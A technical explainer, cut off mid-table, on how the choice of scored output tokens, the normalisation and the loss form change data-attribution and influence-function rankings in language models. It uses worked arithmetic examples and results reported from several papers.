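# How the choice of scored output tokens changes attribution conclusions in language models

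## What attribution methods measure in a language model

In research on language models, attribution means identifying which training examples, internal components or prompt words are responsible for something a model wrote. Researchers use it to find the data behind an unwanted behaviour, to select training data, and to judge whether a model is reciting or generalising. For each of these uses, they must first decide which part of the model's output to explain.

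In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked a model to calculate (7 - 4) * 7 and to think step by step. The model worked out the bracket (7 - 4 = 3), multiplied (3 * 7 = 21) and ended with a sentence giving 21 as the answer. An analyst looking for the training documents behind this response must choose whether to trace the working, the final 21, or both. Ruis and colleagues traced both. Someone who only wanted to know whether the answer appeared in the training data might trace the final 21 alone, and could find different documents.

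### From text to a number

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters $\theta$, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

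Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the response. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the text before it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term is the log-probability of one token. It is zero if the model was certain of the token and more negative the less likely the token was. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their log-probabilities are about -0.11, -0.69 and -0.22. These add up to -1.02, the logarithm of the whole response's probability, 0.36. About two thirds of the total comes from the token with probability 0.5.

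The text each token is conditioned on matters as much as the sum. In the arithmetic example, the closing 21 comes after a line that already ends in "= 21", so its log-probability mostly reflects how likely the model is to repeat a result it has just written. Computing how likely the model is to reach 21 from the question alone would require summing the probability of 21 over every working the model might have written, weighted by the probability of that working, and there are far too many to enumerate.

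The cross-entropy loss, which training reduces, is the negative log-probability. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) sums this loss over tokens, while *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) averages it. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient.

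### Three kinds of cause

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods by what they attribute the output to. Data attribution measures how the output would change if training had left out an example or weighted it differently. Component attribution measures how the output changes when the analyst alters part of the network, such as a neuron or a whole layer, while the model runs. Activation patching, for example, swaps in values from another run. Attribution to prompt tokens measures how the output changes when the analyst removes or alters part of the prompt, or how sensitive the output is to small changes in that part.

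Zhang and colleagues argue that the three families share their techniques and differ mainly in what they assign scores to. Their framework takes the output $f(x)$ as given. This causes no problem for an image classifier, because the natural output to explain is the score of one label. A response of several sentences has no such obvious number, so the analyst has to construct one.

### The target function and the token mask

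That number is the target function: a single quantity, computed from the output, whose causes an attribution method looks for. The literature has several names for it. Grosse and colleagues write of a "measurement", Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, of an "observable", and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) has "attribution objective". When the aim is to explain a particular piece of text, the usual choice is a weighted sum of token log-probabilities:

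$$f(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \, \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The weights $m_1, \dots, m_T$ form the token mask, and the tokens with non-zero weight are the scored tokens. For the arithmetic response, three possible masks look like this:

| Part of the response | Whole-response score | Reasoning only | Answer-only score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the bracket, 7 - 4 = 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
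| Multiplying, 3 * 7 = 21 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Words introducing the answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Final 21 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A zero removes a token's probability from the score but leaves the token in the text, so the model still processes the working before it reaches the final 21. The third row is a judgement call, because an analyst could reasonably treat the introductory words as part of the answer.

Grosse and colleagues give every token in the completion a weight of 1 and every token in the prompt a weight of 0. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss "masked to the answer span", where the answer is the part of a fine-tuning example that follows the prompt. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and in research on it, "answer" can mean the full response, including the reasoning.

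Training examples also have masks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses the standard instruction fine-tuning loss, which counts the response tokens but not the instruction tokens. The mask on a training example should match the one used in training, so an analyst has little choice there, but can choose the mask on the query, meaning the prompt and output under study.

Gradient-based methods also require a differentiable target function, as *Concept Influence* (2026) states, so that small changes in the parameters produce smoothly varying changes in the score. Whether an answer is right or wrong is not differentiable, so Ruis and colleagues, who were interested in accuracy, used cross-entropy as a stand-in. To check the substitution, they removed highly ranked documents from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model and trained it again. Accuracy fell significantly more than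 when they removed the same number of documents at random.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library, describes a workaround for behaviour that no single text captures. The analyst samples several responses, has another language model grade how strongly each one shows the behaviour, and builds a differentiable loss from the grades. The score is still based on token log-probabilities, but the grades help to weight them.

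### The question behind an influence function

Influence functions are a technique from robust statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought into deep learning in 2017. As Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) explains, they estimate how a model's trained parameters, and therefore its outputs, would change if the training set contained one more copy of a given example. Retraining would measure this change directly but require one training run per example, so influence functions approximate it from the finished model.

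The derivation gives example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss. The best parameters, $\theta^*$, shift slightly in response, and the target function shifts with them. The influence of $z$ is the rate of that shift:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = \left.\frac{d f(\theta^*(\epsilon))}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta^*)$$

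The formula is easiest to read from the right. The gradient of the loss on $z$, with the minus sign, is the direction in which extra training on $z$ pushes the parameters. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse converts that direction into a parameter change, which is small along directions where the training loss would rise steeply. The gradient of the target function then converts the parameter change into a change in the score. With $N$ training examples, multiplying the result by $1/N$ predicts the effect of adding one copy of $z$, and multiplying by $-1/N$ predicts the effect of removing one.

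A positive influence means that more weight on $z$ raises $f$. If $z$ is the query itself, with the same tokens scored on both sides, the two gradients point in opposite directions, and the minus sign makes the influence positive. This is the expected result, because training on a response makes it more likely. Sign conventions vary. Sindlinger and colleagues score an example by how removing it would change the query's loss, so a positive score also marks a helpful example, though their formula has no minus sign.

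Of the three factors, only the gradient of $f$ depends on which output tokens the analyst scores. Because training gradients do not depend on the query, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) stores them once and reuses them for many queries. The same stored gradients can be used with a whole-response score and an answer-only score, though the resulting rankings may differ.

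The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large neural networks. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace $H$ with a related matrix that has no negative curvature and add a constant, called damping, so that an inverse always exists. The new formula approximates a more local effect, that of nudging the trained model towards $z$ while penalising changes to its other predictions and to its parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues note that such changes to the formula move the estimate away from the effect of leaving an example out. They add that this effect is itself highly sensitive to randomness in retraining.

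### EK-FAC and gradient similarity

The Hessian is the hardest part to compute. For a model with a billion parameters, it has a billion billion entries, too many to store or invert. EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, makes the problem manageable in three steps. It treats the network's layers as independent, so that each layer has its own block of the matrix. It approximates each block by combining two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. Finally, it uses gradients from the full model to re-estimate the curvature along each direction those matrices define. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have a million each.

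Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to run influence functions on models of up to 52 billion parameters, restricting the calculation to the multilayer perceptron layers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, have since run it on a 110-billion-parameter model with four graphics processors. The method also needs a gradient for every candidate training example. Grosse and colleagues estimated that covering an entire pretraining corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining itself, so they searched only part of it and shared the work among many queries.

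Gradient similarity avoids the Hessian altogether. Its best-known form is TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derived from a single training step. If the model takes a step of size $\eta$ on example $z$, the loss on a query $z'$ falls by approximately

$$\eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z', \theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$$

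The dot product is positive when the step that helps $z$ also helps $z'$, and negative when that step hurts $z'$. Adding up these amounts over every step that used $z$ gives its total contribution. In practice, analysts sum over a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, instead, which may reduce accuracy, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. In a small test of the single-step approximation on a network that classifies handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual changes in loss. To trace a chosen set of tokens, analysts replace the loss on the query with $-f$.

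Sindlinger and colleagues describe TracIn with only one checkpoint as an influence function that replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. Over a full run, TracIn instead divides the improvement made during training among the training examples. Garima and colleagues illustrate the difference with duplicates. Deleting one of two identical documents may change nothing even though the pair mattered, whereas TracIn credits both.

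Neither shortcut is very accurate. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and compared attribution scores with the results of 400 retraining runs. The rank correlation for EK-FAC averaged 0.26 over 50 queries. MAGIC, which uses more compute and differentiates through the entire training run, reached 0.98. Two analysts who score the same tokens can therefore get different rankings because of estimation error alone.

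### The choice of tokens as part of the question

Some disagreements between attribution results would remain even with better estimation, because the results can answer different questions. Suppose one analyst scores the whole response to (7 - 4) * 7 and finds documents that teach the order of operations, while another scores only the closing 21 and finds worked solutions that end by restating their result. The two lists might share no documents, and both could be right. The first concerns why the model was likely to write this response, and the second concerns why it was likely to end with 21 given the working it had already written. An error arises only if someone uses one list to answer the other question.

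A score for a whole response combines the effects on all its tokens, as a word problem from Grosse and colleagues illustrates. The model had to add Natalia's sales of clips in April and May, and it calculated 48 + 24 = 72. Its response contains the word "clips" eight times and the number 72 twice, and every occurrence contributes to the score. After the researchers set aside five passages that merely repeated stray words, the most influential text for an 810-million-parameter model was a legal document about clips in an elevator accident. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top two passages were a solved trigonometry problem and a calculation of average numbers of friends. These passages look far more like a source of arithmetic skill than the elevator document does. But that document's total score does not show whether it made the number 72 more likely or only the word "clips".

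Sometimes the software determines which output tokens are scored. The EK-FAC implementation used in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) could only aggregate influence over the full completion. A ranking from such a tool reflects influence on the full completion, even if the analyst was interested in a single word.

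## How the choice of scored tokens enters an influence score

The target function appears in the influence formula only through its gradient. Because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, a document's score is the sum of its influences on the individual output tokens, each multiplied by that token's weight in the mask. Applying a different mask to the same response changes the weights but not the token influences.

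### The score as a sum over tokens

Let $g_t$ be the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, the log-probability of output token $t$. The gradient of the target function is then $\sum_t m_t g_t$, and substituting it into the influence formula gives

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \, \mathcal{I}_t(z), \qquad \mathcal{I}_t(z) = -\,g_t^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta^*)$$

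Here $\mathcal{I}_t(z)$ is the influence of document $z$ on token $t$ alone. Moving from a whole-response score to an answer-only score changes which $\mathcal{I}_t(z)$ terms the score includes, but not their values.

This additivity does not depend on the approximations behind influence functions. If researchers retrained the model without $z$ and measured every token's log-probability again, the change in $f$ would still equal the weighted sum of the changes in the token log-probabilities, because $f$ is a weighted sum of those log-probabilities. A poor estimate of the Hessian makes the token influences wrong, but their weighted sum still equals the estimated influence on $f$.

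The loss on a training document is also a sum over tokens, with a minus sign. If $h_s$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the document's token $s$, the two minus signs cancel and the score becomes a double sum:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = \sum_{t} \sum_{s} m_t \, g_t^{\top} H^{-1} h_s$$

*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro et al., 2026) gives this double sum and a version for gradient similarity that omits $H^{-1}$. The terms of the sum form a grid with a row for each output token and a column for each training token. A mask on the query sets the weight of each row. For a 21-token response and a 512-token document, the grid has 10,752 entries. These are combined into one score for the document, so very different patterns can produce the same score.

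*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* computes the whole grid of token-to-token influence scores. It replaces the inverse Hessian with a covariance between losses, measured across many slightly perturbed copies of the model. Covariances are additive, so the token-level scores still sum to the score for the whole sequence. On the open model Pythia-2.8B, the strongest links were between words and their translations ("She" and "elle") and between numerals and their spellings ("3" and "three"). The paper argues that EK-FAC is impractical for this purpose because it would need a separate scoring pass for every token.

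For one short response, this need not take so much computation. Grosse and colleagues compress query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then score them all in a single pass over the training data. An analyst could enter a 21-token response as 21 queries, one per token, and store the 21 influences for each document. Trying another mask would then only require summing the stored influences for the tokens it selects.

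### A worked example with two documents

For example, a response might have 20 reasoning tokens and 1 answer token. Document A adds 0.02 to the log-probability of each reasoning token and doesn't change the answer token's. Document B raises only the answer token's log-probability, by 0.30. The last column below averages the influences within the reasoning and within the answer, then averages the two results.

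| | Influence on the 20 reasoning tokens | Influence on the answer token | Whole-response score | Answer-only score | Average of the two span averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 0.02 each | 0 | **0.40** | 0 | 0.01 |
| Document B | 0 each | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** | **0.15** |

The whole-response score ranks A first, although A has no effect on the answer. The other two scores rank B first. B makes the answer about 1.35 times as likely, while A makes each reasoning token 1.02 times as likely and the full reasoning trace about 1.49 times as likely. These invented effects are large, since Grosse and colleagues found that influences above 0.1 on a whole completion were rare, but the ranking depends only on their relative size.

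Changing the token weights can easily reverse the order in the table. If each reasoning token has weight $r$ and the answer has weight $a$, A scores $0.40r$ and B scores $0.30a$, so B ranks higher when $a > \frac{4}{3}r$. Averaging within each span first gives the answer 20 times the weight of a single reasoning token.

A whole-response ranking can also change with the number of tokens the model writes, even if each document's contribution per token stays the same. If the model had reached its answer in 10 reasoning tokens, with the same effect on each, A's total would have been 0.20 and B would have ranked first. At 15 reasoning tokens, the two documents would tie. Averaging within spans removes this dependence on length, but it gives the reasoning and the answer equal weight, a choice that does not follow from the mathematics.

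Influences on different tokens can also cancel. Suppose document C adds 0.35 to the answer's log-probability and subtracts 0.02 from each reasoning token's. Its answer-only score is 0.35, which is higher than B's, but its whole-response score is -0.05. Grosse and colleagues restricted their search to documents with positive influence on the completion. Applied to the whole response, that restriction would discard C, even though C has the largest effect on the answer.

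### Normalising by the query

Analysts often rescale scores before ranking documents. For a single query, rescaling can change the order only if the divisor differs between documents.

Ruis and colleagues divide each score by the information content of the completion, which is its negative log-probability in nats. For a given query, this divisor is the same for all 5 million documents, so their order doesn't change. Dividing by the number of scored tokens also preserves the order. In the worked example, it changes 0.40 and 0.30 to 0.019 and 0.014, and A remains first. The norm (length) of the query gradient is another shared divisor.

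These divisors do matter when someone compares or combines queries. Ruis and colleagues needed one because their completions differed in length. They found that individual documents usually had less influence per nat on reasoning questions than on factual ones, a comparison between queries that depends on the unit. The divisor also affects pooled scores. Suppose one document adds 0.50 to a response with 100 scored tokens, and another adds 0.20 to a response with 5. The first document ranks higher if the analyst sums raw scores over both queries, but the second ranks higher if the analyst divides by length before summing, because the scores are then 0.005 and 0.04.

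*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* pools 307 to 462 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each grammatical phenomenon. It averages within each type of pair and then across types, so that types with more pairs do not get more weight. This is the same decision as averaging within the spans of a response, but for a dataset.

Two queries' scores can also be combined by subtracting one from the other. Sindlinger and colleagues rank documents by their influence on a correct sentence minus their influence on an incorrect one. They first convert each influence into a cosine, which involves dividing by the norm of that sentence's gradient. The two gradients have different norms, so this ranking can differ from one based on influence on the difference between the sentences' log-probabilities.

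Length can also affect which queries enter the pool. Sindlinger and colleagues count a model as having learned a sentence pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher log-probability. Summing over tokens favours the shorter sentence. Averaging makes the result depend on how the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits words. Their tokenizer splits "only" in two but keeps "even" whole. For their largest model, switching from sums to averages lowered the share of correct preferences from 75.0% to 62.1% on reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and raised it from 86% to 99% on words such as "anymore", which need a negative context. The ranking of the attribution methods they compared did not change.

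### Normalising by the training document

Dividing by a property of the training document can reorder the list even for one query. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* divides by the norm of the document's own gradient, measured with the inverse Hessian:

$$r_f(z) = \frac{\mathcal{I}_f(z)}{\sqrt{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)}}$$

If this norm is 4 for document A and 2 for document B, their whole-response scores become 0.10 and 0.15. B now ranks first, even though the mask hasn't changed. Two analysts who score the same tokens can therefore rank the documents differently if only one of them normalises.

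The raw score estimates the effect of adding or removing a copy of the document. The normalised score measures how closely the document's gradient lines up with the target function's gradient, regardless of the size of the document's gradient. For one query and the same Hessian, it ranks documents in the same order as the cosine used by Sindlinger and colleagues, because the cosine differs only in also dividing by the query's norm.

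That extra divisor does affect additivity. The document's norm does not depend on $m_t$, so $r_f(z)$ is still a weighted sum over output tokens. A cosine is not, because it also divides by the norm of the query gradient, which changes with the mask. The cosines for the separate tokens of a response therefore do not add up to the cosine for the whole response. Summing them amounts to applying a second mask that gives more weight to tokens with small gradients. The correlations that *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* uses for its word pairs do not add up either, although its raw covariances do.

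The main practical reason to normalise gradients is that their norms vary with document length. If a document's token gradients have similar sizes and point in unrelated directions, the norm of their sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens, while the norm of their average shrinks by the same factor. Without normalisation, a summed loss therefore favours long documents and an averaged loss favours short ones.

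*LESS* (2024), a method for selecting instruction-tuning data, uses averaged losses. Its gradient norms fell sharply as completions grew longer, and selecting data by raw dot products produced a training set of much shorter examples. Models trained on that set did markedly worse than models trained on data selected by cosine similarity, and sometimes worse than models trained on randomly selected data. These results suggest that cosine similarity helps by keeping short answers from dominating. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* says instead that the cosine in *LESS* keeps long answers from dominating, which would fit a summed loss, but both papers use an averaged loss.

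*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found a similar bias when ranking fine-tuning examples by how much they might weaken a model's safety. Without normalisation, the 1,000 examples with the highest risk scores had responses averaging only 12 tokens. But when the researchers grouped examples by length and fine-tuned a model on each group, the model trained on the group averaging 3 tokens had the lowest attack success rate, at 1.82%, so short responses were not dangerous in themselves.

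Normalising can improve a ranking even on a task for which theory recommends the raw score. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) removed components of its attribution method one at a time and found that scaling gradients to unit length was key to finding both passages that state a fact and passages that raise the fact's probability when the model trains on them. The second result surprised the researchers, because the raw dot product directly estimates that effect. They suggest that the scaling removes noise. If so, an analyst who wants to predict the effect of deleting a document has a reason to check both the raw and the normalised scores.

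Taking absolute values also changes the order of documents. Anders and colleagues rank by absolute influence, so a document that makes the response less likely can appear at the top. Their query joins the prompt to the response, and they describe computing the loss on the combined text. This would also credit documents for making the user's question more likely.

### What a mask leaves in place

Masked tokens still serve as context for the scored ones, as the gradient of a single layer shows. Liu and colleagues write the weight gradient of a linear layer as a sum over token positions, where each term is the layer's input at that position multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. Under an answer-only score, the loss has one term, but the sum still includes every earlier position. The gradients at the reasoning positions are generally not zero, because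 the attention layers pass information from those positions to the one where the model predicts the answer. Keeping only the answer's position in the sum would therefore not give the influence on the answer's log-probability.

An answer-only ranking can therefore contain documents that seem to be about the reasoning. In the arithmetic example from the previous section, documents with worked multiplication might affect how the model processes "3 * 7 = 21", and therefore the probability it assigns to repeating 21 in the answer.

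A document can score zero under an answer-only mask and still affect the answer. Document A has no influence on the answer once the reasoning is fixed, but it makes that reasoning more likely. Without the document, the model might have reasoned its way to a different answer. An answer-only score leaves out this indirect effect because it does not average over the reasoning traces the model could have written.

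Masks on training examples work the same way. When fine-tuning gives the instruction tokens zero weight in the loss, the instruction still affects the gradient of every response token that follows it.

### Attributing influence to tokens in a training document

The double sum can also show which part of a document is responsible for its score. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues split the training gradient into one contribution per token position and coloured each passage accordingly. They added up all the rows of the grid and displayed the columns, so their heatmaps show where in a document the influence on the completion comes from, but not which words of the completion it affects.

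Grosse and colleagues warn that a token's share of the influence score does not measure the effect of deleting that token. The contribution at one position depends on the layer's input, which carries information from earlier tokens, and on the gradient at its output, which carries information back from later ones. If the model gathers the content of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may receive a large share even though removing it would change little. The heatmap also highlights the token before the predicted one, because the update happens where the model makes its prediction. When a passage is influential because the model predicts "George" in "President George Washington", the heatmap highlights "President". Grosse and colleagues learned little from whether individual tokens had positive or negative shares.

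They also tried a more direct definition, asking what would change if one token were erased. Every training token is both an output the model learns to predict and an input that provides context for later predictions. Erasing a token as an output means setting its term in the loss to zero. They found no satisfying definition for erasing it as an input, so they settled for replacing its embedding, the vector that represents it in the model, with zeros.

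The output version takes little computation. The analyst moves the model's parameters slightly in the direction $H^{-1} \nabla_\theta f$, which makes the query response more likely, and records how much the log-probability of each training token changes. Running the model once before and once after this change gives the influence of every token in the document. For the prompt "Water is composed of", completed with "hydrogen and oxygen", the most influential passage discussed hydrogen-powered cars and contained the same statement. The word "water" was the most influential input, and "hydrogen" was the most influential output.

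*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* similarly scores each training token by the absolute difference in its log-likelihood between two updated models. For a query about style, the scores highlighted first-person narration. Because absolute values discard the sign, the scores show where a document is sensitive but do not add up to its signed influence.

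Token shares can also help identify suspicious results. Grosse and colleagues noticed that documents often looked irrelevant to the query when their influence was concentrated on very few tokens. They divided the square root of the sum of squared shares by the sum of absolute shares, and marked a document as spurious if the ratio exceeded 2/3. The ratio is 1 if one token has all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens split it equally and 0.58 if three do, so the rule catches documents whose influence is mostly on one or two tokens. Grosse and colleagues could not tell whether these cases were errors or real effects.

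### The objection from token dependence

Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026) argue in *Correcting Influence* that existing estimates of token-level influence are unreliable. They say that influence functions assume the components of the training objective are independent, but the tokens in a text are highly correlated, so a token's score mixes its own effect with the effects of the tokens around it.

The sums in this section do not require tokens to be independent. The log-probability of "New York" is the log-probability of "New" plus the log-probability of "York" given "New", however strongly the second word depends on the first, and the derivative of that sum is the sum of the derivatives. The influence formula does not require training documents to be unrelated either. It describes how the minimum of a weighted sum of losses moves when one weight changes, and this holds for any fixed set of documents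 that satisfies the formula's other conditions. Statistical independence matters for generalising from a sample to a population, which is a separate problem. Dependence between tokens or documents therefore does not invalidate document scores or the effect of the mask on them.

The objection is stronger against a common reading of the heatmaps, in which a token's share shows the effect of replacing that token. Replacing "New" in a training document would also change the context in which the model learns to predict "York" and everything after it. No single token's share includes all of these effects, as Grosse and colleagues had already cautioned. The objection does not rule out a narrower reading, in which a token's share of the loss is, to a first approximation, the effect of training on the same text without rewarding the model for predicting that token.

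Yu and colleagues propose computing influence on internal features instead of tokens. They insert a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the model's activations with a few active features at a time, and map influential features back to the words that activate them. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 98.67% of feature pairs were nearly uncorrelated, compared with 64.9% for text embeddings. Removing the most influential features damaged the model's answers more than removing features chosen by activation strength, by frequency or at random.

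These experiments support the method's choice of features, but they did not include tokenwise influence as a baseline, so they do not show that the method identifies influential training words better than that older approach. Yu and colleagues also treat the test example as a fixed context and divide only the training examples, so an analyst using their method would still have to choose which output tokens to score.

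Dependence between tokens does complicate estimating the Hessian. The curvature estimate grows in proportion to $T$ if the gradients of a sequence's $T$ tokens are independent, but in proportion to $T^2$ if they are identical, a 512-fold difference for a 512-token document. Grosse and colleagues first fit EK-FAC's small matrices as though tokens were independent, then re-estimate the curvature along each resulting direction using gradients summed over whole sequences. They acknowledge that this can still miss correlations that don't align with those directions, and they expect the correlations to be weak for grammatical roles and strong for a text's overall topic. The remaining error could therefore be larger for a mask that scores topic words than for one that scores function words.

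## How loss form and averaging weight individual tokens

A token mask determines which tokens enter the target function, but not how much each one contributes. If the model is almost certain of a token, the gradient of that token's log-probability is close to zero, so the token adds almost nothing to an influence score even with a mask weight of 1. In the arithmetic example, the closing 21 repeats a result the model has just written, so it adds almost nothing to a whole-response score. Tokens in training documents that the model has learned well also have little effect on the score.

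### The factor of 1 - p

The size of the effect follows from comparing the log-probability of a token with its log-odds. For a token with probability $p$, the log-odds are $\log p - \log(1-p)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of $\log(1-p)$ is $-\frac{p}{1-p}$ times the gradient of $\log p$, so

$$\nabla_\theta \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(1 + \frac{p}{1-p}\right)\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{1-p}\,\nabla_\theta \log p$$

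Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\log p$ for the cross-entropy loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLO}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the negative log-odds. Rearranging gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLO}}$$

The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length.

| Probability of the token | Factor 1 - p | Log-odds | Approximate rise in log-probability when the log-odds rise by 0.1 |
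|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.001 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.0001 |

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient of the negative log-odds with respect to the logits always has a length between 1 and about 1.41, however confident the model is. The cross-entropy gradient approaches zero as the token's probability $p$ approaches 1. With cross-entropy, a token with probability 0.999 has 1/500 of the weight of a token with probability 0.5, if their log-odds gradients are equally long.

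This is not an error for small changes. A token with probability 0.999 can barely become more likely, so its log-probability can barely rise. But the token can become much less likely, and a linear estimate of a large drop can be badly wrong. Suppose removing a set of documents would lower the token's probability from 0.999 to 0.5. Its log-odds would fall by 6.9 and its log-probability by 0.69. Extrapolating from the slope of log-probability with respect to log-odds at 0.999 predicts a fall in log-probability of 0.007, about a hundredth of the real one.

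### When the factor changes a ranking

If the query has only one scored token, the factor $1-p$ scales every document's score equally. An answer-only score for a one-token answer therefore ranks documents the same way whether the target function is the log-probability or the log-odds.

When several tokens are scored, each has its own factor. Suppose a response has one token with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.99, and the mask is all ones. Document A raises the log-odds of the uncertain token by 0.02, and document B raises the log-odds of the confident token by 0.10. Summing log-probabilities gives A about 0.01 and B about 0.001, so A ranks first by a factor of ten. Summing log-odds with the same mask ranks B first by a factor of five.

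Using log-odds changes the ranking of documents only if the analyst computes them token by token. Computing the log-odds of the whole response, which has probability $P$, divides every document's score by the same $1-P$, so the ranking stays the same.

Training documents have the same factor. If $u_t$ and $v_s$ are the log-odds gradients of output token $t$ and training token $s$, the double sum from the previous section becomes

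$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = \sum_t \sum_s m_t\,(1-p_t)\,(1-p_s)\; u_t^{\top} H^{-1} v_s$$

The $1-p_s$ terms remain even when the query is a single token, and they can reorder documents. If a document states the fact an analyst is looking for but the model has memorised the sentence, the words that carry the fact contribute little to the document's score.

This term belongs in the formula because cross-entropy is the loss used in training. But it is computed from the finished model. When the model first trained on the document, the fact was probably surprising and its tokens had large gradients. A score computed after training can miss that early contribution, because the gradients shrank once the model learned the fact.

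### A benchmark of invented facts

Yu, Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters with the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, or CATT. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on documents about invented facts, so that the model could not have learned them anywhere else. In the Function Bindings task, each fact is about a made-up function that returns the same invented value for every integer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in seven genres, including tutorials, unit tests and cheat sheets. Each query is an unfinished sentence, such as "The output of f7(67) is", whose answer is a single token. The queries use a wording and a range of inputs that never appear in the documents.

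The second task, Rule Routings, teaches rules for sorting everyday objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch. Each object has four properties, only one of which decides the queue. The queries use nouns and combinations of properties that do not appear in the training documents.

The main experiments used 50 facts and up to 50 differently worded documents per fact. For Function Bindings, the researchers also built a version with distractors, which are single lines that copy the query's format and end in the right value but describe a different function. The measure is recall, the fraction of the $N$ documents stating a fact that appear among the $N$ highest-ranked documents.

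Standard scores did poorly. TRAK compares compressed log-odds gradients, then multiplies each document's score by 1 minus its average token probability. Its recall fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with 50, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. With distractors, TRAK's recall was close to zero throughout. BM25, a search formula that only matches words, stayed at 0.89 or above in every setting, so the evidence was in the text but the gradient methods failed to rank it highly.

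Yu, Wang and colleagues then scored the training documents using negative log-odds at each token instead of cross-entropy, and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In the setting with distractors and 50 documents per fact, the dot product of gradients had a recall of 0.01 without these changes. Averaging only the top ten tokens raised recall to 0.30, switching to log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and making both changes raised it to 1.00. The query was one token, so none of these differences could come from the query side.

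Across six methods and all three datasets, the combination added between 35 and 72 percentage points. The highest-scoring tokens also changed. On Function Bindings without distractors, the token for the correct value appeared among a document's ten highest-scoring positions at 5 to 11 times its base rate under log-odds, but at 0.2 to 1.3 times under cross-entropy. In one Rule Routings document that states the right rule, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to the item names, and the document ranked 1,499th of 1,500. Log-odds moved the weight to the outcome words, and the document rose to 12th.

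### How much of the gain comes from averaging

Yu, Wang and colleagues describe the failure as dilution, meaning that averaging over the whole document obscures a few informative tokens. Their results for other ways of combining the same token scores suggest that dilution explains only part of the failure. The table gives recall on Function Bindings with distractors, averaged across the different numbers of documents per fact.

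| Method and training loss | Average of all tokens | Sum of all tokens | Average of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product, cross-entropy | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
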